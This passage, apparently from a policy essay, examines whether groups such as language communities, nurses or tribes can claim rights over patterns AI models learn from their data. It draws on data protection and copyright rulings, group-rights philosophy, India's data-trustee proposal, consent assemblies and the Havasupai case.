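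Nolte and colleagues altered selected weights in GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model, to change the US president's last name from "Trump" to "Macron". The edited model gave the new name when they used the original wording, and it still answered an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower correctly. But when they reworded the question about the president, it answered "Trump". Retraining without the data would be more reliable, but the energy alone can cost several million dollars for a large model. Developers may prefer to block the answer with a filter, which leaves the data in the weights.

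Even finding out what to erase is hard, because the weights can't be searched by name. Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers could try likely prompts or ask the person to propose some, and should warn that the results are incomplete. KC, Neekhra and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) that it is unclear how anyone can fully exercise such rights against information held in a model's weights.

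Better methods may eventually make it possible to remove one person's data from a trained model, but this would not solve the problem for a group. Removing every trace of one Māori speaker's recordings would leave the model's ability to use Māori intact, because the language was never that speaker's personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR also does not help speakers act together.

### What copyright leaves free

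Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but leaves ideas, facts and methods free for everyone. Members of the World Trade Organization accept this rule in Article 9(2) of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice accepted that copyright could protect an eleven-word extract if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation, but not single words. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), it held that the programming language users write in to instruct a piece of software is not a form of expression of that software, so the software's copyright does not cover it. A newspaper therefore owns its articles, but not its house style or the habits it shares with the rest of the country's press.

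Copyright is poorly suited to a group's material, even when that material is expression. It usually requires an identifiable author, and in the EU it generally ends seventy years after the author's death. A traditional song with no identifiable author is usually free for anyone to use, so a model that reproduces it word for word may not infringe any copyright.

A 2019 EU directive also lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has reserved that right. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Reserving the right gives rightholders, including a community that owns the copyright in its own archive, some control over the copying that happens before a model learns from a work.

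### Whether a model contains copies

If a model holds a protected text, the author has a claim. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether models hold protected works.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The Munich Regional Court upheld the claim on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found two acts of reproduction: the model's memorisation of the lyrics and its output of them to users. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values instead of a plain copy.

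OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers copying works to build a training corpus, but held that it does not cover the memorisation that follows. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that a memorised lyric is a lasting copy that no longer serves any analysis. Because this reasoning depends on the lyrics being recoverable, it does not protect whatever else ChatGPT learned from the same songs, such as how German pop lyrics rhyme.

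The same court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, Suno may no longer copy six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", or train on them without consent, and must disclose its profits. Neither ruling was final at the end of July. A ban on training gives rightholders control over everything a model would learn from their songs, including patterns that copyright doesn't protect. But Suno could still learn the sound of European disco from music it has licensed.

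GEMA is a collective body and won for its members, but its claims are more like the claims that authors settled with Anthropic than like a claim to a language, because each concerns a particular work with particular authors.

The London ruling, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, came on 4 November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its complaint about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The High Court still had to decide whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, which it would be unlawful to import. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because she found that the model's weights are the product of patterns learned in training and neither store nor reproduce the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

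TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, written just after the Munich ruling, says the decision looks like a clear defeat for OpenAI but finds parts of the reasoning unconvincing. The Munich and London courts disagree less than the headlines suggest, since neither treated a learned pattern as a copy. The Munich judges had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London judge found that the model held no copies, and they applied different statutes.

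In *Like Company v Google*, a publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised its article. In 2025 the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether training counts as reproduction when a model learns by observing and matching linguistic patterns. Unlike a Munich ruling, the Court's interpretation of EU copyright law binds the courts of every member state. If the Court answers yes, publishers whose articles a developer copied would have rights, but the Hungarian speakers whose language the model learned from those articles would not.

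### A daughter and her father's records

Courts have occasionally let someone object to the use of data about another person. The best-known example is *Guðmundsdóttir v Iceland*, which the Supreme Court of Iceland decided on 27 November 2003. A 1998 law provided for a national database of medical records, which a subsidiary of the genetics company deCODE would run. Patients could opt out, but the authorities refused when Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked them to keep her dead father's records out of the database.

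The Court held that she could not opt out in her father's place, because the law gave relatives no such power. But it found that she had a privacy interest of her own, since anyone who learned of her father's hereditary traits might infer things about her. It rejected the state's argument that coding the records protected everyone in them, because the records could include enough other details, such as age, home municipality and marital status, to identify a person. The Court ruled in her favor because the law's safeguards were too weak to meet the constitution's protection of private life.

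The court recognised that a person's privacy can depend on data about somebody else, which is what Mary would need to argue. It did not recognise a right of the family as a whole or give Icelanders a say in what researchers learn about the population's genes. Guðmundsdóttir objected on her own behalf to inferences about herself.

The Court also did not have to decide how close the connection must be. An inference about a child from a parent's records is fairly strong and concerns one identifiable person. Inferences between cousins, or between people who share only an ethnic background, are weaker and affect many more people, so a right that covered them all would give thousands of people a veto over the same records. The precedent might help members of a group if a model predicts their health from other members' records. It is much less useful to speakers of a language, because a model's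 ability to process Māori does not in itself reveal anything about a particular speaker.

### Between data protection and copyright

KC and colleagues take a broad view of individual privacy, arguing that AI can harm someone even when no system discloses a record and every step is lawful. In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor discusses it with a chatbot that remembers conversations, and later asks the chatbot to help fill in an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital check-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues want the law to look at the whole chain of events, but they still require a real effect on the individual whose information moved from one setting to another.

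A learned pattern often can't be traced to an individual who could claim rights over it. Suppose a developer trains a model on shift notes by nurses at a hundred hospitals. No test recovers a name or a sentence from the notes, and the developer sells software that writes shift notes. Hospitals buy it and employ fewer nurses. No nurse can point to information about herself in the model, so data protection law does not apply to it. The model reproduces no passage from the notes, so there is no copy to sue over, and in many countries the employer would own the copyright anyway. There are good reasons to leave general knowledge free for everyone, but neither body of law addresses whether the nurses should have had a say.

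Both laws have more force before training. A developer needs a legal basis to collect personal data and usually has to tell people what it is doing, and it needs permission or an exception to copy protected works. Te Hiku Media holds its own recordings and can set terms for as long as it controls access to them. It has refused companies that wanted them. A group whose speech or writing is already spread across the web under thousands of owners can't control access in the same way.

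## Identifying the group and who may speak for it

A group that can't control access to its data has to base its claim on the fact that a model has learned its members' language, work or habits. A developer who receives such a claim has to find out whether these people form a group that can hold a right, and whether the sender may speak for them. A group with a good claim can lack anyone to make it, and an organisation with offices and lawyers may represent hardly anyone.

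### Six kinds of claimant

A state is a group defined by law, with citizens, a territory and a government that can sign agreements. A people with its own institutions has a common history, usually common descent, and a council or similar body that can decide for it, whether or not the surrounding state recognises that body. A language community is everyone who speaks a language. Nobody keeps a list of the speakers, and they may live in a dozen countries.

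Members of an occupation, such as nurses, share a kind of work. They are much easier to deal with once they have a union or a professional body, as Germany's composers have in GEMA. An online community, such as the volunteers who draw the world map OpenStreetMap, shares a place and some rules. OpenStreetMap is one of the cases in *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024), which looked at several ways people jointly produce data and found significant gaps in the rights of communities and collectives.

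The last kind is a cluster that exists only because an algorithm sorted people together, such as borrowers whom a lender's software marks down because they shop late at night. They have never met and usually don't know that the cluster exists. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains that a community needs common knowledge, meaning that its members know what they share and know that the others know it too. Strangers who all speak English will keep struggling in their own languages until they find out that the others speak it. Likewise, the borrowers can't organise until somebody tells them what they have in common.

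### Whose right is it?

Philosophers who accept that groups have rights disagree about who holds them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, there are two main accounts, which Peter Jones was among the first to distinguish. On the collective account, the members hold the right jointly. On the corporate account, the group holds it as a single entity with its own moral standing.

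Joseph Raz gave the best-known version of the collective account. For Raz, a person has a right when that person's interest is a good enough reason to put somebody else under a duty. A group has a collective right when three conditions hold:

1. People's interests justify putting somebody under a duty.
2. They have these interests as members of a group, in a good that is public to the group. (Every member can enjoy a public good, and one member's enjoyment leaves no less for the others.)
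3. No single member's interest in the good would justify the duty alone.

Take a demand that a developer test its speech model in Māori before release and publish the error rates. The results would serve every speaker. One speaker's interest hardly justifies the expense, but the interests of many thousands might. If uᵢ is the strength of person i's interest and B is the burden on the developer, there is a collective right when

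uᵢ < B for every person i, and u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≥ B

On Raz's account, if the burden is 100 units and each speaker has one unit at stake, 2,000 speakers have a right to the tests and 50 do not. The numbers are only illustrative, since Raz does not use any and nobody can measure interests this finely. A right that depends on the number of speakers is a problem for endangered languages, whose speakers may need protection most. Part of the answer is that each of the 50 probably has more at stake. Raz also allows other people's interests to count, and many people who will never speak an endangered language have an interest in its survival.

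On the corporate account, a group has to be more than a list of people. Peter French contrasts people standing at a bus stop with an organisation like the Red Cross, which has rules, offices and ways of reaching decisions, and which stays the same organisation as people come and go. Christian List and Philip Pettit require a group to be able to form beliefs and aims and act on them consistently. Dwight Newman asks for less. He requires only that a group keep its identity when its members change and have interests of its own. For example, a football club has an interest in fielding its best team, and a player it drops shares that interest as a member, even if he resents the decision.

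Michael Hartney objects that only the lives of individual people have ultimate value, so a group can't hold a moral right. This is a problem for the corporate account but hardly for Raz's, which gives the group no standing apart from its members. But *Group rights and shared interests* points out that this leaves stamp collectors on a par with nations, since Raz's account treats both as just individuals with a common interest.

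A regulator can use both accounts, because they help with different parts of a claim. Raz's account helps to decide whether a developer owes the group anything. The corporate account, in French's or List and Pettit's strict version, helps to decide whether the group can exercise any rights it has. A group with no way of reaching decisions can't give or refuse permission. It would first have to form a body that can, which is the idea behind Data Rights Associations, though a demand for accountability doesn't require such a body.

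### Applying both accounts

| Claimant | Do shared interests ground a duty (Raz)? | Does the group have standing of its own (corporate)? |
|---|---|---|
| State | Yes, where its citizens share the interest | Yes |
| People with its own institutions | Yes | Yes |
| Language community | Yes, more easily if it is large | Disputed |
| Occupation or creators' body | Yes | Only through a union, guild or similar body |
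| Online community | Sometimes, since members may want different things | Only if it has rules and a way to decide |
| Algorithmic cluster | Perhaps, for protection against harm | No |

Philosophers who write about corporate rights disagree about whether a language community can hold them. Adina Preda thinks a group can hold rights only if it is organised and has a decision procedure, so individual speakers may have rights concerning their language but the community has none. Miodrag Jovanović ascribes collective rights to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups but not to companies or trade unions. Preda's view implies that speakers need an organisation before they can refuse anything as a group. On Jovanović's view, the community already has the right but still needs someone to exercise it, so the dispute matters less in practice than it seems.

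The difficulty for an algorithmic cluster is Raz's second condition, that people have the interest as members of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the group has to exist beforehand. Pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic are united only by their interest in safe walkways, yet together they might have a right that the city build some. If so, the borrowers might have a right that somebody check the lender's software. But they can't license, refuse or bargain as a cluster, and the cluster may disappear when the lender updates its model, so a regulator would have to act for them.

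States satisfy both accounts so easily that we learn little from applying them. A government can own an archive and license it, but whether it may also speak for a language or a people within its borders depends on its relationship with them, which neither account covers.

### Members who disagree

Any group that makes decisions overrules some of its members. This is rarely a concern in a tennis club, because unhappy members can leave, but people can't leave a group defined by mother tongue or ancestry. Critics of group rights fear that such rights mostly strengthen conservative elites at the expense of women, dissenters and smaller minorities within the group.

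Will Kymlicka and Denise Réaume respond by treating the right as one held against outsiders. On Réaume's view, a linguistic minority can require the majority to make room for its language, but it can't force reluctant members to speak it. By the same reasoning, a group could impose conditions on an AI developer but couldn't forbid its own members to work with that developer.

This is a good answer when the group wants disclosure, testing or payment, because the members who disagree lose little. It doesn't work for a veto, because a developer may learn the language from the members who cooperate. The group seems to have to bind those members or give up the veto. Newman holds that a group's demands on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. A court could use this test to strike down a ban that benefits only the leaders, but the test wouldn't help much when members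 sincerely disagree about what is good for them.

### Diaspora speakers and outside authors

The people who supply data and the people its use affects may be the same, overlap or be entirely different. Tennison calls them donors and victims, while conceding that some "victims" benefit. Suppose emigrants upload most of the video in a language, and a developer uses it to build a speech model for public offices in the home country. The emigrants are the donors, but the model's mistakes affect people at home.

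Tennison's example of a biobank suggests dividing the decisions. Donors' representatives could decide how to collect the data and what to charge for it, while representatives of patients and the public decide who may use it and for what. The same division could work between a diaspora and a home population if both have some organisation. But many diasporas have dozens of associations or none at all. There is no good answer in those cases, and the best a regulator can do is invite as many as it can find and publish who was missing.

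Outsiders such as missionaries, linguists or learners may have written much of the text in a small language. This weakens a demand for payment that rests on the group having produced the data, and the outsiders may have a claim of their own. A demand for accountability remains as strong, since native speakers have more reason to complain if a model learns their language from clumsy text by non-native writers.

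### Governments that claim for other peoples

A government has officials, lawyers and a seat at international meetings. A people inside its borders may lack these, and the government can present its own interests as theirs. Kurdish speakers live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and no national government represents them all. A similar problem arises when a government that censors the press makes a claim on behalf of its country's journalism, as China's could for its state media.

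A regulator can ask for evidence that the people authorised the government to speak for them, such as a vote or an agreement with the people's own organisations. This works where they can organise freely. If the government bans their organisations, nobody can give or refuse authority, and the regulator learns only that the people have no representative. The regulator can still withhold money and control from the government and order disclosures that don't need a representative.

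The state should not speak for a minority just because the group's own leaders look unrepresentative. It would also have to serve the members better, and some philosophers dispute that it would.

### India's plan for data trustees

In 2019 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) asked a committee of eight experts, chaired by Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, how to regulate data that identifies nobody. The committee published a draft in July 2020 and received more than 1,500 responses. Its revised proposal, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), starts from a gap in data protection law. Once data is anonymous, no identifiable person can exercise rights over it, so the report proposes giving those rights to the community.

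The committee defined a community as any group "bound by common interests and purposes" whose members interact socially or economically, even if only online. The definition covers language communities and occupations, but probably not a cluster of borrowers who have never interacted. A community would exercise its rights through a data trustee, which could be a public body or a non-profit organisation. The process would have worked as follows:

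1. The trustee proposes a dataset that would benefit the community.
2. A new regulator checks that the dataset serves the public interest, that enough community organisations have expressed interest and that the trustee can manage it.
3. The trustee asks the companies and public bodies that hold the data for particular fields. If one refuses, the regulator decides.
4. Organisations registered in India can ask the trustee for access, for a small fee. Individuals can't.

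The trustee would owe the community a duty of care and would have to provide a way to complain. Each dataset would have only one trustee. The committee foresaw that some trustees might become powerful enough to influence policy, and left it to the regulator to consider what to do. An article in The Wire argued that people affected by trustees' decisions should be able to challenge them, and that the committee had offered no workable framework for community-led governance.

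The plan would also have given communities little say over what a model learns. Trustees could request raw and aggregate data from private companies, but not insights a company derives with its own algorithms, and the patterns in a trained model would probably count as such insights. Community rights also could not interfere with a company's own use of the data it had collected. The committee identified five principles, including the community's consent, in existing rules on resources such as traditional knowledge and genetic material. It explained how the other four had shaped its recommendations but left out consent. This fits the reading in IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons* that the draft's main purpose was to make data widely available and that companies' obligations to share it needed a legal basis.

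The committee wanted a national law on non-personal data, but the law India enacted in 2023 covers personal data. The government issued the rules for that law only in November 2025, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Deccan Herald reported that a 2022 draft policy proposed opening non-personal data to public and private bodies. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as still under deliberation.

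In May 2026 a committee of senior civil servants approved a framework for sharing government data, including for AI. Officials run it, industry representatives attend by invitation, and communities have no seat, according to MeitY's *Interoperable & Integrated Government Databases*. A handbook that MeitY launched in October helps the institutions that hold data, rather than the communities it describes, to share it for AI training while keeping control of it, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, conclude that India mainly treats non-personal data as a national economic resource and that the role of intermediaries remains unclear. India has kept data sharing from the 2020 plan but dropped the community trustee.

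### Consent assemblies

Instead of appointing someone to decide for a group, one could ask a sample of its members. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, in *From Clicks to Consensus* (January 2026), propose consent assemblies, which they model on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. The steps are:

1. A regulator or company submits a written request describing the proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects.
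2. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, selects members by lottery. Ordinary citizens' assemblies send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations and pick 30 to 200 volunteers who together resemble the population. A consent assembly might also balance members' attitudes to privacy.
3. Members hear from the company, independent lawyers and engineers, and campaigners, and question them.
4. They deliberate in small groups and all together, and ideally negotiate conditions with the company.
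5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.
6. If the technology or the law changes, the organiser convenes a new assembly with different members.

Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to buy images from several platforms to train an image generator. The general assembly that considers the request includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's photographs. Women and racialised people also meet in an assembly of their own. The general assembly refuses, mainly because users could not have foreseen this use when they accepted the platforms' terms.

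These scenarios are hypothetical. An expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed them, but Kyi and colleagues report no trial and call for empirical work. They cite encouraging evidence from ordinary assemblies, including a study in which 90% of proposed policies had more than 70% agreement. They also mention assemblies that worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, but those asked what the public wants from AI in general. Deciding whether to permit the use of a particular group's data is a different task, and members might agree less readily when their own language or livelihood is at stake.

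The lottery needs a population to draw from. A national regulator can use a census, but a language community has no register, so organisers would have to decide who belongs before they could consult anyone. Online meetings would let speakers abroad take part if organisers could find them.

Kyi and colleagues also want individuals to be able to opt out of the assembly's decision. This works reasonably well for someone's photographs but not for a language, because one speaker's opt-out won't keep the language out of a model, and if enough speakers opt out of a refusal, they can undo it.

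The proposal also doesn't settle whether the developer may proceed when members fall short of the 75% threshold. If 70% want to refuse, for example, no recommendation goes forward. A group that cares about control would want a failure to agree to mean that the developer has no permission. Even a clear refusal is provisional, because the developer can revise its request and ask for another assembly.

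### A checklist for standing

Someone judging whether a claimant has standing can ask:

1. Whom does the claim cover, and can an outsider tell roughly who they are?
2. What interest do they share, and is it strong enough to justify the duty they want to impose?
3. Did they supply the data, does the model affect them, or both?
4. Does the demand require a decision by the group, or could the developer meet it without one?
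5. If it requires a decision, who authorised the claimant, and can members overrule or replace it?
6. What happens to members who disagree or live elsewhere, and does anyone else have a better claim to speak for them?

Suppose hospitals buy software trained on nurses' shift notes, and the nurses' union asks for disclosure and a say in how hospitals use it. The union has a membership list. Nurses share an interest in their jobs and in accurate notes, they wrote the data, and the software affects them. The union also has elected officers who can make decisions about the software's use and whom members can vote out. Some nurses don't belong to the union and some want the software, but the union is asking for terms of use, not a ban. It has standing at the hospitals where it represents the staff, but would need further evidence to speak for nurses elsewhere.

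The Indian committee's examples of trustees included the state government of Manipur for data on the Meitei language, but that government's claim to speak for the group is doubtful. Suppose it demands a licence fee from a company whose model has learned Meitei. The speakers are fairly easy to identify and share an interest in how the model handles their language, but they supplied the data, not the government. Some of them live in Assam or Bangladesh and can't vote in Manipur, while many voters there are not Meitei. Winning a state election doesn't authorise a government to sell a licence to a language, and an association of speakers might well have a better claim. If the government asked only for the model's error rates in Meitei, a regulator could agree at once, because it hardly matters who makes that request. The regulator should hold back the fee until speakers' organisations inside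 and outside Manipur have accepted the terms.

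## Arguing from shared stakes in data

Even if a nurses' union or an association of Meitei speakers is entitled to speak for its members, it may still have to explain why they should have a say in what a model learns. It could answer that the model affects all of them, including those who never supplied data. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed this answer in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) with consumer data and scoring systems in mind, so it needs some testing before anyone applies it to a foundation model.

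### How one man's photograph affects another

Viljoen's argument has four steps:

1. Companies collect data about people mainly to learn about populations.
2. They apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features, including people who supplied nothing.
3. The interests of the people affected do not reduce to the interests of the people who supplied the data, so rights for suppliers cannot protect them.
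4. Governance therefore has to be collective.

Data about a person used to be valuable mostly because it told a company about that person. Viljoen accepts that this is still partly true, but argues that the distinctive value of such data today lies in predicting or changing the behaviour of similar people. She rejects the comparison with pollution, which economists treat as a side effect. A factory's owners would gladly be rid of its smoke, whereas a company that could no longer draw conclusions about other people would have little to sell. Her account fits targeted advertising well, but a bank records a customer's balance mostly to keep track of that customer's money.

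Viljoen uses tattoos to illustrate how data about one person can affect others. In 2018, activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to pictures of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos to develop recognition software. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, whose software police use to judge whether a tattoo indicates gang membership. The company trains the software on a photograph of Adam's tattoo, and the police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

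If the police photographed Adam in custody, a right to refuse would probably protect both men, because Adam would use it. So Viljoen changes the example. Adam has left his gang and regrets joining. He posts his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI buys the site. Adam has consented and approves of the result, but the police still detain Ben.

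Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical data relation and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. A horizontal relation connects people who share a trait and lets somebody use data about one of them on another. Ben is affected in the same way whether the photograph came from Adam or from a stranger. Paying Adam does not help Ben, and neither does giving Adam the right to stop the police from using the picture against Adam himself. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a shorter version of the argument, Viljoen writes, "As a rule, I cannot consent on behalf of another", but in her view the digital economy works as if people could.

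Ben has some rights of his own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an inference about an identified person is itself personal data under both the GDPR and India's data protection law. Where such a law applies, Ben might be able to see the label "gang member" and contest it. But like the speaker whose conversations a company transcribes, he gains these rights only once someone uses the model on him, and a successful challenge would not help the next person with the tattoo.

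The last step needs a moral premise, since people affect one another in many ways that nobody thinks a public body should govern. Viljoen's premise is equality, and she holds that producing data is wrong when it creates or worsens exploitation or domination between groups. Her real example is the US immigration agency ICE, which bought phone location data to find undocumented immigrants. Millions of people supplied such data through games and weather apps on much the same terms, but the risk fell on those whom ICE might arrest. She doubts that much is at stake in classifying people as redheads who like cats, because they have no history of being oppressed as a group. Speakers of a language or members of an occupation therefore can't rely on this premise merely because a model has learned something they have in common.

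### Democratic governance without group ownership

Viljoen compares two imaginary organisations that record every household's water use. Watercorp is a company that might sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg is the public water authority of a drought-prone area, and it uses the same data to share out water fairly. Strong individual rights would apply equally to both, so any household could refuse either one or demand payment.

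One resident, Cate, objects to Waterorg's plans. Withholding her data would achieve little, because Waterorg can estimate her habits from similar households. If many people refused, Waterorg would plan badly and the poorest districts, where shortages are worst, would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg may collect the data even without consent, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes and conditions. Watercorp's households have no such say, and would still have none if they were paid.

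She therefore argues for democratic governance through institutions that represent everyone with a stake and weigh their interests against one another. One proposal she finds promising comes from Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats. Companies would hold data for a limited period, as drug companies hold a temporary monopoly, and a public trust or independent agency would then take over the data.

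Viljoen takes no position on whether data is property, and she does not conclude that Ben's group owns the tattoo data or the software. If the law does treat data as property, she supports public trusts and common ownership and opposes individual claims to a share of its collective value. She also criticises private data trusts that pool the rights of the people who supplied data, because these would represent Adam but not Ben. A group that demands payment because its members produced the data needs a different argument.

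One could object that a law forbidding police to detain people because of a tattoo would protect Ben without anybody governing data. Viljoen could fairly reply that a legislature passing that law is democratic governance. But then her conclusion is compatible with ordinary legislation, and it doesn't show that the people affected need a body of their own, such as the Data Rights Associations she co-proposed.

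### Group privacy and predictive privacy

Other scholars describe the same problem in terms of privacy, as in the essay collection *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot 2017). Group privacy can mean a group's interest in keeping outsiders from learning what its members share. Floridi's example is a private funeral, where the mourners want privacy together and it would be odd to say that each of them has a separate right to it. Group privacy can also mean an interest in what outsiders infer about people who share a trait. Only this second meaning bears on learned patterns, since people who speak a dialect in public are not keeping it secret.

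The second kind also covers people who don't know that they form a group. In *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, Mittelstadt (2017) argues that people an algorithm has grouped together have a collective interest in the information it creates about them and in what others do with it. The late-night borrowers whom a lender scores lower would have this interest. Mittelstadt wants decision-makers to balance the group's interest against individual privacy and the social, commercial and scientific benefits of analytics, so these can outweigh it.

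In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2023) starts from the person a prediction is about. If a small share of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, that is enough to train a model that estimates everyone else's from what they like and post, including that of users who deliberately left the field blank. On Mühlhoff's definition, somebody violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction does not have to be right, because a lender who wrongly guesses that someone is ill can do just as much harm as one who guesses correctly.

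Mühlhoff sets this apart from several neighbouring ideas:

- By his account, Loi and Christen's "inferential privacy" covers only logically valid inferences, while most predictions are bets on the likeliest outcome.
- Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right to reasonable inferences. For Mühlhoff, even a reasonable inference can be a violation.
- Group privacy, as he reads it, requires mistreatment on the scale of a group. Predictive privacy does not.

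Mühlhoff still wants a collective remedy. He would let affected groups and the community as a whole exercise rights such as access and deletion, and would restrict the processing of anonymised data that companies can use to build predictive models.

Mühlhoff and Viljoen would probably disagree about Cate. If Waterorg estimates her consumption from her neighbours' data and rations her supply against her will, that fits Mühlhoff's definition of a violation. Viljoen would allow it if residents had decided on the scheme together. But neither would accept that protecting the people in the training data is enough. *You Still See Me* (2024) adds that a system's usefulness can itself be an intrusion, however well its developers protected individuals. Privacy-preserving training can even help a model generalise, which may make it better at predicting things about people who were never in the data.

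### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai Tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into the spread of diabetes in the tribe. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. Between 1990 and 1992 researchers took blood from more than 200 people. They soon concluded that diabetes was increasing too quickly for genes to be the cause.

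Scientists at Arizona State and elsewhere continued to study the samples and published work, including at least four doctoral dissertations, on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, the consent form allowed research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the donors believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research.

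The tribe found out in March 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked who had given permission. In May it banished the university's staff from the reservation. The tribe and 52 of its members sued separately in 2004. In its notice to the university, the tribe distinguished its members' "personal privacy" from its own "cultural and religious privacy" and offered to settle for 50 million dollars. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explains that the tribe's sovereignty and its claim to be the Canyon's guardian rest on that belief.

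A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe brought as guardian of its members, but let it pursue others, such as fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. The plaintiffs won an appeal in 2008, which concerned only whether they had notified the university properly. Mello and Wolf's *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010) reports that on 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay 700,000 dollars to 41 members. It also agreed to return the blood samples, help with a health clinic and provide scholarships. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) adds that the university's governing board promised to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development. The tribe as a body therefore received cooperation rather than money.

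Removing the donors' names would probably not have avoided the dispute. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai says the same thing about the tribe whether or not it names anyone, and it reflects on members who never gave blood. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (Fullerton and Lee, 2011) points out that US rules nonetheless exempted research on samples that nobody could link to a person. Hiding the tribe's name as well might have spared it some of the stigma, but a study of where the Havasupai came from has to say whom it is about.

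Fullerton and Lee also reviewed 148 papers that used a collection of DNA from 1,050 people in 51 populations. For each sample, the collection records only the place, the population and the donor's sex. Most of the research matched the collection's purpose, but a minority could stigmatise a population, for example by suggesting that some peoples are more prone to addiction. Fullerton and Lee acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

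The Havasupai case is good evidence that anonymity doesn't remove a group's stake in research about it, but weaker evidence that a shared stake alone could win in court. The donors could also complain as individuals, because the researchers had gone beyond what the donors thought they had agreed to. People whose language a developer scrapes from the web usually have no such complaint, because the developer has promised them nothing.

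### From scoring people to general-purpose models

In Viljoen's example, TattooView AI labels Ben, and an officer acts on the label. A model that drafts nurses' shift notes need not label anyone, but most of Viljoen's argument still applies to it. The developer wants patterns that work for everybody, and no single note matters much. A nurse who wrote none of the notes can lose work to the software, and rights for the nurses who did write them would not help her.

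It is hard to decide who shares a stake in the data. TattooView AI affects people with particular tattoos, but a foundation model learns from an enormous range of people and affects nearly everyone, which suggests that a legislature, rather than any one group, should govern it. A group still has a distinct stake when someone uses the model in a way that affects that group in particular.

General models can still be used to score people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an AI agent at a lender that infers from a borrower's name and address that she is a woman in a small town. The lender needed no special classifier because a general model has learned from other people's data what names usually indicate. If the agent then treats her worse, Viljoen's argument applies almost unchanged. Mühlhoff, in the announcement of a talk at TU Wien (2023), calls trained models "the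 biggest blind spot", partly because others can reuse them for purposes like this.

A model can also put a group's skills to work without predicting anything about its members. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes a company that trained an assistant on the conversations of its most successful customer support staff and gave it to more than 5,000 workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant had learned how good agents talk to customers, and the other workers could now use that skill.

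Ekelhart and colleagues trace how a worker's single decision can become part of an AI model. A worker rejects the assistant's reply to a customer in difficulty and writes a better one that grants an exception. The company logs both replies, and a quality team approves the worker's version as an example. The pair becomes training data that teaches a model to prefer the worker's reply, and the adjusted model becomes part of the next assistant. At first anyone can see who wrote what, but by the end nobody can separate out the worker's contribution, and the company keeps the ability the model learned from it even if the worker leaves.

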